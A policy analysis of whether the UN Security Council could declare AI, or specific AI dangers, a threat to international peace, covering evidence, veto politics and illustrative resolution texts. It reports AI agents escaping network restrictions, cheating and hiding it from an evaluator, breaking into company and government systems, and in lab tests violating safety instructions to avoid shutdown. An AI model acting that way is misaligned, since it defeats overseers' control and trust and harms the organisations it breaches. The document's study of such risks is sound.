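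In *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026) nonetheless argue that OpenAI is to blame because it failed to oversee its own test. They say the panel has presented corporate misbehaviour as "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes". They are right that a company can be responsible for an accident it did not intend. But they are a little unfair to the panel, whose press release gives neglect of basic cybersecurity as the "immediate lesson". The panel's more serious worry is that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals that nobody chose.

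This disagreement affects what the Council could say. If the breach was mainly due to one company's carelessness, American courts and regulators are the obvious bodies to deal with it. If it came from training methods that the whole industry uses, the danger is more general and less tied to a culprit. The Council does not need a culprit to determine that there is a threat to the peace, so the second explanation would suit sponsors better, though it is also harder to prove.

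### What happened in 2026

Russia complained in 2011 that the case for putting climate change on the Council's agenda relied on hypotheticals. The same complaint about AI would have been fair for several years but is now only partly fair.

The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, reports that agents in OpenAI's cybersecurity training and tests got around restrictions on their network access between May and July 2026. They cheated an evaluator, tried to hide it, and compromised parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems. *UN Panel Calls For Stronger Safeguards As AI Agents Advance*, from dpa-AFX, reports that about 1,200 agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. *Loss of control*, an opinion column in DT Next, says Anthropic then reviewed its own systems and admitted that its models had broken into three outside organisations.

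The Hugging Face attack, as the panel describes it, harmed computer systems, and both companies are American. Hugging Face reported the attack to the FBI, so it first reached the authorities as a suspected crime rather than a dispute between governments. The company's chief executive, Clément Delangue, later told the Council that "we were attacked by AI, but more importantly, we defended ourselves with AI", according to Legit.ng's *OpenAI and Anthropic CEOs Warn UN Security Council*. The breach alone was plainly not a threat to the peace. By comparison, Ebola had killed thousands of people when the Council acted in 2014, and climate change was already driving people from their homes when the Council issued its cautious statement in 2011.

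A similar breach could endanger peace if the victim were in another country. Suppose agents from an American company damaged a Chinese power grid during a test. Chinese officials might think it was an American attack, and might not believe the company if it said its agents had acted unprompted. The two governments seem to take this possibility seriously. Arab News reports that before their leaders met in September 2026, they discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents serious enough to affect national security. They discussed it directly rather than through the Council.

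Predictions of much worse events are harder to use. Yoshua Bengio, the panel's co-chair, told the Council that the dangers were "imminent", but the panel's brief doesn't estimate how likely a severe loss of control is or when it might happen. Climate scientists can at least say roughly how far the sea will rise at a given level of warming. In July Bengio had said that science cannot currently guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm, either by itself or through malicious users (UN News (2026)). The lack of a guarantee is a good reason to be careful, but it is weak evidence that a threat exists, which is what the Council must determine under Article 39.

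The speed of change is one reason AI may be easier than climate change to call a threat to the peace. The panel cites a study in which the length of software tasks that leading systems can complete has doubled every four to seven months. It also draws on the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a separate assessment that Bengio also chairs, to describe an "evidence dilemma" in which governments must act on thin evidence or wait until it may be too late. The Council has dealt with fast-moving dangers more readily than slow ones, at least in the case of disease. But Ebola was still spreading when the Council met, whereas OpenAI had stopped the agents' activity long before the meeting of September 2026, so members had an alarming example to discuss but no ongoing emergency.

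AI has done less harm so far than climate change but is developing much faster. A sponsor would find it easier to argue that the Council should act soon than that it should already have acted.

### Four routes to international harm

The Stimson Center noticed that speakers at the Council's 2025 debate raised so many different worries about AI that it was hard to tell which were for the Council to deal with. Four of the worries are plausibly connected to international peace. They differ in how directly the problem leads to harm abroad and in how good the evidence is.

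| Danger | Path to harm in another country | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Short once someone has a weapon, since disease crosses borders | AI lowers the expertise needed, but nobody knows by how much |
| AI in military command | Most direct | Reports of AI in targeting; no known case of AI starting a war |
| Cyber attack | Direct if the target is abroad, though a war would need further steps | Strong on what models can do, weaker on conflict between states |
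| Loss of control | Least clear | Laboratory tests and a few real incidents |

Biological weapons are the easiest of these to fit into the Council's earlier work. Resolution 1540 already treats the spread of such weapons as a threat to international peace and security, so members would only have to accept that AI makes a recognised threat worse. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI finds that AI is progressively lowering the expertise needed to develop and use engineered biological agents. But the panel lists the extent of the risk, and the conditions under which it could lead to a deliberate pandemic, among the questions that "remain poorly understood". The evidence is therefore a better basis for precautions than for a confident finding. A would-be attacker needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information, and the panel does not claim to know how far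 AI makes up for a lack of them.

AI in military command has the most direct path to war, because armed forces already have the systems. In November 2026 Secretary-General António Guterres told the Council that today's wars had become proving grounds for AI-enabled targeting, and that both states and armed groups could obtain such capabilities. He called the potential integration of AI with nuclear command "a recipe for catastrophe", according to Xinhua's *UN chief calls for cooperation to set up guardrails for AI* (2026). AI is thus already used in targeting, while its integration with nuclear command is a possibility he was asking governments to rule out. Military AI is much easier than climate change to link to war, because connecting a weapon with a war doesn't require a statistical study. But states regard weapons as ordinary means of defence, and the Council has not called tanks or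 missiles in general a threat to the peace.

The strongest evidence of what AI systems can do concerns cyber attacks. According to BISI's *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a think tank's summary of the expert assessment, the UK AI Security Institute found that models could complete apprentice-level cyber tasks half the time, up from 10 per cent in early 2024. The UN panel has more recent test results, in which the best models reproduced known software flaws in 83 per cent of cases in 2026, up from about 23 per cent a year earlier. The panel also says criminals have used AI to help with attacks. However, the same skill lets defenders find and repair flaws, and the panel credits AI with a large rise in the number of security bugs fixed in the Firefox browser. Most cyber attacks also do not lead to fighting, so a sponsor would have to describe a further step that connects them with peace,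 such as retaliation by a state whose hospitals or power stations had failed.

Loss of control has the least certain path to a danger on the scale of a war. The panel says three conditions have to coincide: an agent has a goal that conflicts with what people intended, it is capable enough to pursue that goal, and its surroundings allow it to. Laboratory tests had shown systems violating safety instructions to avoid being shut down, and all three conditions were present outside a laboratory in the Hugging Face breach. The panel adds that such failures can cross national borders, but how they would lead to a danger on the scale of a war has not been established. More capable agents might do far more damage, or companies might learn to contain them, and the panel separates what the incident showed from what could happen later.

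The climate evidence is better than the AI evidence in one respect, because researchers could study a century of conflicts and weather. AI has no comparable record, and much of the relevant information belongs to companies. According to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, government experts mostly receive the test results that developers choose to share. Any government can measure the temperature, but if American and Chinese firms hold the best evidence on AI, a sceptical member could say the Council has no independent basis for a finding.

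These differences make a general finding on "AI" hard to defend. The four dangers have different causes and remedies, and much AI has nothing to do with any of them. The panel describes how AI has been used in India to screen more than 600,000 people for an eye disease that can cause blindness, while terrorism has no such benefits. A finding about a particular danger would avoid this difficulty. For biological weapons or cyber attacks on essential services, the causal chain would also be shorter than the one from emissions to conflict. For loss of control, the chain might be no shorter, and the evidence is thinner.

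### A scientific panel and a dialogue, but no treaty

AI has no treaty with nearly universal membership like the UNFCCC, which the Group of 77 could point to in 2007. In August 2025, General Assembly resolution 79/325 set up the scientific panel and a Global Dialogue on AI Governance. According to the UN, the dialogue met in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026 to hear the panel's findings. The panel is meant to inform governments without prescribing policy, and its brief on the Hugging Face breach reviews methods from aviation and nuclear power but recommends none of them. The dialogue lets every state speak but cannot impose duties on anyone.

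The Assembly also limited both bodies to the "non-military domain". The panel therefore did not assess autonomous weapons or AI in military command, and it regards chemical and biological misuse as outside its mandate where military matters are involved. The dialogue's launch meeting in September 2025 also left out military AI and concentrated on the economy, science and society, according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A supporter of Council action could argue that the Assembly excluded the matters closest to international security from the new bodies' mandates, so the Council would not be taking over their work.

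This answer is fair for the panel and the dialogue, but less so for the UN as a whole. The Assembly has separate recurring processes on military AI, as the NYU Center on International Cooperation points out, and experts in Geneva discuss autonomous weapons. An opponent who objects that other forums exist therefore has to name a different one for each danger, which was less true of climate change.

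The new bodies could nonetheless give the encroachment objection a new basis. According to UN figures that the panel cites, 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the main discussions on governing AI. Their governments have good reason to protect a dialogue that finally includes them, and to resent the Council's fifteen members settling the subject first. Guterres recommended the dialogue and the panel to the Council in November as the means to build cooperation, so a member that preferred to leave AI to them could quote him.

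The encroachment objection would become stronger if states built a more powerful international institution for AI. On 21 September 2026, 22 countries adopted a declaration, initiated by Finland's president and Norway's prime minister, that AI "must remain under human direction". dpa-AFX reports that Guterres drew attention to a call for states to explore an international institution that could set standards, help with verification and convene governments when AI systems reach certain levels of capability. If such an institution came to resemble the UNFCCC, opponents could say that the Council should leave AI to it. Supporters could answer that the Council would be backing the institution, as it backed the World Health Organization over Ebola. For now the institution is only a proposal, and the objection is weaker for AI than it was for climate change.

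Supporters can also cite the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI, whose September press release suggests that keeping AI safe may now concern "collective security" and not only how companies are run. Maintaining collective security is the Council's main job. The wording is tentative, and the panel's members do not represent governments. But they include nationals of all five permanent members of the Council, and their Preliminary Report records broad agreement among them, so Russia or China could not easily dismiss it as a Western document.

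### Who would pay, and who can veto

Measures against climate change would cost nearly every country something, which is one reason large developing countries opposed giving the Council a role. Controlling the most advanced AI would impose direct costs on far fewer countries, because most have no company that trains such models. Those without one might worry about losing access to AI, but they would give up much less than by burning less coal. Sponsors might therefore find nine votes more easily than on climate change, if they could reassure developing countries about access.

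The two countries that would give up the most, the United States and China, both have vetoes. Together they have 90 per cent of the computing power in the largest clusters, so they would be the main subjects of any rules on frontier development, even if the Council addressed the rules to everyone. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a projection that the biggest American cloud companies will spend about $770 billion on capital investment in 2026, up from roughly $150 billion in 2023. President Trump told the General Assembly in September that he would not "stifle growth of something that will be bigger than the Industrial Revolution", as quoted by Arab News. China might welcome a finding that slowed its American competitors, but it could also be used against Chinese companies.

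The United States and China are also the two largest emitters of greenhouse gases, yet neither blocked the 2021 climate draft; the United States voted for it and China abstained. The draft would have placed no obligations on emitters, so these votes are weak evidence of how either country would treat a determination that could lead to binding rules. Calling military AI a threat to the peace would meet wider resistance, including from Russia. The NYU Center on International Cooperation expects the permanent members that are building such capabilities to resist regulation.

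A permanent member may vote on whether its own conduct is a threat to the peace. Article 27 of the Charter says that "a party to a dispute shall abstain from voting", but this rule covers only decisions under Chapter VI, on the peaceful settlement of disputes, and one provision on settlement through regional organisations. A determination under Article 39 belongs to Chapter VII, where the rule does not apply. The American, British and Soviet leaders deliberately drew this distinction at Yalta in February 1945, agreeing that a great power should not be able to block efforts to settle its disputes peacefully but should be able to veto enforcement.

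The rule that a party to a dispute must abstain would not apply to a general finding on AI, because a finding about a technology has no parties to a dispute. It could apply if, say, an American company's AI agents damaged another country's hospitals and the two governments quarrelled over compensation. If the injured state asked the Council to recommend a settlement under Chapter VI, the United States would in principle have to abstain, though members have rarely enforced the rule. The United States could still veto a determination that there was a threat to the peace.

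The veto matters less when a text targets people whom no permanent member wants to protect, such as terrorists seeking weapons of mass destruction. Even then, members can disagree over new wording on technology. In September 2026, they were due to adopt a presidential statement on terrorism after talks that were reportedly tense, partly because of its references to technology, according to Global Issues' *Security Council LIVE* (2026).

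A permanent member's interests can also change when it is harmed itself. The United States wanted a general finding on terrorism in 2001 because terrorists had just attacked it. An AI disaster in the United States or China might have a similar effect, particularly if the system came from abroad. The Hugging Face breach was far too small to do this, and both the company at fault and its main victim were American. Two months later the United States still rejected any global control of AI.

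## Which resolutions on AI could the Council adopt?

The Council could plausibly ask for a report on how AI is affecting a particular war, and might condemn terrorists' use of AI to obtain biological weapons. It is very unlikely to call advanced AI in general a threat to the peace, because the United States and Russia have both taken positions that suggest they would veto such a resolution. No member has published a draft on any of these subjects. The clauses in the table are illustrative, and nobody has proposed them in these words.

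| Subject | Illustrative clause | Closest Council text |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced AI in general | "*Determines* that the development of advanced artificial intelligence constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Resolution 1373 (2001), on terrorism |
| Biological weapons | "*Determines* that the use of artificial intelligence by non-State actors to acquire biological weapons constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Resolution 1540 (2004), on weapons of mass destruction |
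| A particular incident | "*Determines* that the disruption of hospitals in [State] by artificial intelligence agents operating from abroad constitutes a threat to international peace and security" | Resolution 2177 (2014), on Ebola |
| A named conflict | "*Recognises* that the use of artificial intelligence is aggravating the conflict in [State], and *requests* the Secretary-General to assess this in his regular reports" | Resolution 2349 (2017), on the Lake Chad region |

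### Advanced AI in general

A general finding that AI threatens the peace would resemble resolution 1373 only in form. In 2001 the Council condemned terrorism, which hardly any government defends, whereas most AI is lawful and much of it is useful. Judging by the Council's debates on climate change, opponents would probably argue that the subject belongs in another forum, that the Council is unrepresentative, and that the finding could lead to coercion.

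Russia has already made the first two objections. Its deputy ambassador, Dmitry Polyanskiy, told the Council in September 2025 that discussing AI there was premature and inappropriate, according to TASS. But he also said that the race between geopolitical rivals to develop AI could pose an existential risk to humanity, as the arms race does. Similarly, even the members who did not want the Council to deal with climate change in 2021 accepted that the danger was grave.

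The law would probably not prevent the Council from finding that AI is a threat to the peace. Security Council Report's *Maintaining International Peace and Security in the Age of Rapid Technological Change* (2026) describes the UN Charter as technology-neutral, because its rules concern the effects of an action and not the means. The International Court of Justice has said that the rules on force apply "regardless of the weapons employed". This neutrality supports the Council's power to act on harm done with AI, but also makes it odd to single out a technology instead of what people do with it.

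A finding that AI is a threat to the peace would give the Council access to its Chapter VII powers but would not by itself oblige any state to do anything. The Council could then, for example, require every state to license the developers of the most capable models. Article 41 also allows the Council to interrupt "means of communication", which some lawyers read as covering digital networks. Some argue that Article 42 would let it authorise forcible measures by cyber means. Each of these measures would need another vote, but a government that disliked the finding could reasonably cite these powers as grounds for opposing it.

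### Biological weapons

Several governments that distrust broad Council action on AI are worried about its use by terrorists. At the September 2025 debate, China urged the Council to give due priority to misuse by terrorist groups, extremists and criminal networks. Morocco suggested an approach similar to resolution 1540 for AI in the hands of non-state groups. India, which voted against the 2021 climate draft, told the Council in November 2026 that misuse by terrorists was "a matter of grave concern", according to ETV Bharat's *At UNSC Meet, India Flags Risks Of AI Misuse In Conflicts* (2026). A resolution on terrorist misuse would also fit Russia's view that technology becomes a threat only in the wrong hands.

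The objections to climate resolutions would have less force here. The Council has dealt with terrorists and biological weapons for decades, so it would not be taking on a new subject. Opponents could still say that the evidence is limited, since nobody knows how much AI helps an attacker. Some would also object to the Council making law. In a 2024 debate on cyber threats, Egypt said that members should not use the Council "as a legislative body".

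A finding of a threat to the peace would by itself change little in law, because Resolution 1540 already obliges states to outlaw biological weapons in the hands of non-state groups, whatever tools those groups use. The finding might still prompt governments to check whether their laws cover help from an AI model with such weapons. Sponsors could also have the resolution require every state to make developers test whether their models give this help, and restrict it. That would matter much more, but it would subject American companies to international rules, which the Trump administration says it rejects.

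### A particular incident

At least one incident has already crossed a border. The Indian Express reported that, on the day of the Council's September 2026 meeting, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said an AI agent developed by OpenAI had got into an Australian government website in June and accessed non-public files. This was serious for Australia but far too small to count as a threat to the peace. The illustrative clause is written for something much worse, such as hospitals losing power or patient records.

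The main objection would probably be about evidence. Tracing an attack to a computer does not show who ordered it, and holding a state responsible requires proof that it controlled, funded or supported the attack, or at least knew of it and tolerated it. Russia said in 2024 that until governments solve this problem, Council debates on cyber threats "may turn into another exchange of unsubstantiated allegations". The problem is a good reason not to accuse a government too early, but a weaker reason to reject the finding, because the Council called Ebola a threat without blaming anyone. If the words "operating from abroad" were in dispute, sponsors could delete them.

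After such a finding, the Council could call on governments to shut down the agents, preserve evidence and help the victims, and could order binding measures if a government refused. A milder option is an investigation under Article 34, which covers situations that might lead to a dispute and does not require the Council to find a threat to the peace first. Security Council Report notes that Germany proposed investigating cyber conflicts in 2024. Even Brazil, which is wary of creating another forum for cyber issues, has said that the Council may have to respond to specific incidents with tangible effects on peace.

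### A named conflict

The weakest of the four texts follows the Lake Chad model. It would require the Secretary-General's staff to study how AI affects one war, but it would impose no duty on states and would not give the Council access to its Chapter VII powers.

Members have nevertheless refused something similar. In October 2024 they agreed a presidential statement on scientific developments, which Security Council Report calls the Council's first text specifically about technology and peace. Early drafts mentioned expert advice and apparently encouraged the Secretary-General to cover scientific advances in his reports on situations before the Council. Members removed both passages, along with a reference to the need to "anticipate" the effects of science. The final statement contains a commitment to take scientific advances into account more systematically, but no means of doing so.

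But any member could block that statement, whereas members would find it harder to oppose a resolution on a particular war over one paragraph. Sponsors could also cite the experts who monitor sanctions on Islamic State and al-Qaeda, who have reported that Islamic State tried using AI-generated documents to get past identity checks and that al-Shabaab used AI to translate its messages. The most likely objections are that UN staff lack the expertise and money, and that AI is a minor cause of the war. Both objections would sometimes be right, so the request should go only to missions where AI clearly matters.

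### Counting the votes in 2027

Five elected members leave the Council at the end of 2026, including Denmark and Greece. Both joined Slovenia's statement on AI, and after they leave, France will be the only one of the four governments behind it still on the Council. UN News reports that Bahrain, Colombia, the Democratic Republic of the Congo, Latvia and Liberia stay through 2027. Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Portugal, Trinidad and Tobago, and Zimbabwe join in January, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Holds Election of Non-permanent Members of Security Council*.

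| Member in 2027 | Known to have spoken on AI in the Council? | Stated position |
|---|---|---|
| China | Yes | Wants global governance by consensus and priority for misuse by terrorists |
| France | Yes | Says AI risks fall within the Council's remit |
| Russia | Yes | Prefers other forums; sees a threat only in the wrong hands |
| United Kingdom | Yes | Wants governments to oversee AI companies |
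| United States | Yes | Rejects global control of AI |
| Latvia | Yes | Convened the November 2026 debate on technology and conflict; view on a finding unknown |
| Liberia | Yes | Wants the Council to keep paying attention to AI |
| Portugal | Yes, in 2025, before its election | Proposed using AI for better risk analysis and equipping missions against disinformation |
| Bahrain, Colombia, Democratic Republic of the Congo | Unknown | Unknown |
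| Austria, Kyrgyzstan, Trinidad and Tobago, Zimbabwe | Unknown | Unknown |

The source for Liberia's position is the Tamil newspaper Daily Thanthi, which reports only that Liberia and other countries urged continued attention. Bahrain, Colombia and the Democratic Republic of the Congo were already members when the Council met on AI in September 2026, so they probably spoke, but their views are unknown rather than neutral.

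No member has said how it would vote on any of the four texts, so this count covers only sympathetic positions. The general finding has no declared supporters. It could still win a majority, because seven governments' positions are unknown, but a permanent member would very probably veto it. China, France and Russia have all expressed the concern behind the biological weapons text, so its sponsors would need six more votes to reach nine. No permanent member has rejected that idea outright, and the United States is the main uncertainty. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Council not to establish "a global regulatory scheme", but a bare finding about terrorists would not establish one.

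France, the United Kingdom, Latvia, Liberia and Portugal seem open to a report on AI in a named conflict. Sponsors would need four more votes. China might provide one, since it accepts case-by-case discussion of climate change, though it has not said the same about AI. The risk of a veto would depend largely on which conflict the report covered. Russia, for example, would be unlikely to welcome a study of AI targeting in Ukraine.

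No one can predict the votes on the incident text, because they would depend on how bad the damage was and, above all, which country's company had caused it. If the company was American or Chinese, its government would probably veto the text unless it wanted the Council's help.

In May 2022 the United States proposed new sanctions on North Korea, including measures against "malicious cyber activity" that helped pay for its weapons. Thirteen members voted in favour, but China and Russia vetoed the draft. Security Council Report says the cyber provisions appeared to have strong support during the negotiations, so provisions on technology can fail because of the wider dispute even when most members support them.

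### Adapting what the Council already has

The NYU Center on International Cooperation prefers to work with the Council's existing tools. In a paper published in September 2026 it identifies five gaps:

1. The Council has no regular access to technical expertise on AI.
2. Members do not consistently consider AI when they discuss particular countries.
3. Existing bodies struggle to establish who is responsible for harm involving AI.
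4. The meaning of AI for Article 39 is underdeveloped.
5. The Council lags behind the rest of the UN in using AI for its own work, such as mediation and monitoring sanctions.

The centre thinks that a new agenda item or a dedicated committee would need more agreement among the permanent members than exists. It therefore recommends regular briefings, attention to AI in country reports, and more use of expert panels to track violations. It also wants the Council to clarify how AI relates to Article 39. It believes the Council lacks political will more than anything else, and suggests that using AI in peace operations may be the least contested place to begin.

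This advice is sensible for wars that the Council already discusses, and it is close to the fourth illustrative text. It would help less with an accident at an AI company in a country at peace, where no mission or sanctions panel would be watching. Clarifying Article 39 would help more in that case. Members could do this without a resolution, for example by saying in a debate what kind and scale of harm would count as a threat to the peace. Governments would then have some agreed criteria before a crisis, while they did not yet know whose company would be at fault.

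The centre also argues that repeated debates can gradually form customary law, for instance on "meaningful human control" of weapons. This seems optimistic, because customary law depends on what states do and accept as binding, and in the same debates the United States opposed global governance and Russia opposed new limits on military AI.

Security Council Report proposes an informal expert group on technology, modelled partly on the climate group that Germany started in 2020. One or two members could start it without a resolution and hold meetings before mandates came up for renewal. Security Council Report also suggests voluntary pledges like those on climate. A thematic resolution on AI could take years. The Council first debated small arms as a separate subject in 1999 and adopted its first thematic resolution on them only in 2013, though in the meantime it dealt with them through arms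 embargoes and peace missions.

### Is a vote worth forcing?

Sponsors who expect a veto may still want a vote. The 2021 climate vote offers some encouragement, because it put the support of twelve Council members and 113 co-sponsors on record and may have pushed China into abstaining. Since April 2022, the General Assembly has also normally held a debate after each veto, so a permanent member that casts one has to expect questions from the wider UN membership.

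A failed vote also does harm. Crisis Group reported that, after the Russian veto, some of the draft's supporters feared the sceptics would resist climate references in individual mandates more firmly, partly to avoid creating precedents for another general resolution. Most of those references survived, but presidential statements on the subject became rarer. Proposing a general text on AI could similarly make it harder to get modest requests into country resolutions. Crisis Group also thought the failure helped those who say the Council cannot keep up with new threats.

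A successful vote carries a different risk. Once the Council has called advanced AI a threat to the peace, governments might use that finding to justify coercion. A permanent member could veto any later sanctions, but it could not stop another state from citing the finding to justify acting alone. In 2003, the United States and the United Kingdom similarly relied on Council resolutions going back to 1990 to justify invading Iraq. A government that attacked a rival's data centre might cite the finding on AI in the same way. That argument would be legally wrong, because a determination does not authorise force, but sponsors should still state this expressly in the text.

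Forcing a vote on the general finding looks unwise. A failed vote is useful mainly when it reveals a large majority, and there is no sign of one. If a draft won only six or seven votes, the result would mostly show how little support it had. There is a better case for forcing a vote on the biological weapons text once its sponsors have nine votes, because any permanent member that vetoed it would have to explain why it opposed a finding about terrorists.

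### The channel between Washington and Beijing

In September 2026 the United States and China agreed on a channel for notifying each other of serious AI incidents. President Xi Jinping called for stronger communication when he met President Trump that month, and said both countries had a responsibility to keep AI under human control, according to *AI chiefs press UN for global safety rules* (Hürriyet Daily News, 2026).

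The channel makes Council action less necessary for an incident between those two countries. Officials could use it to tell each other quickly that an attack was an accident, whereas a Council meeting would put both governments on the defensive in public. The channel also gives both governments a reason to keep such incidents away from the Council's other thirteen members.

The channel doesn't help a third country such as Australia. Other governments do have a global directory of contacts for cyber incidents, set up through the General Assembly. By January 2026, 121 states had named contacts for it. The directory may be enough for sending a warning or asking for help. But a small state that suffered serious damage and got no cooperation from Washington or Beijing would still have good reason to go to the Council.

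The two governments could also use the channel to establish what happened in an incident, which would remove the hardest obstacle to a Council text on it. If they agreed on the facts and wanted other states to act, for example against a group spreading a dangerous model, two of the five possible vetoes would disappear. But they are not obliged to share what they learn, so for now the channel probably makes a Council finding slightly less likely.

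According to the Iranian newspaper Javan, Secretary-General António Guterres used a speech in November 2026 to call for direct lines of communication to prevent miscalculation, and to tell members that the Council had a special duty to keep competition over new technologies from destabilising peace. He therefore does not seem to regard such lines as a substitute for the Council.
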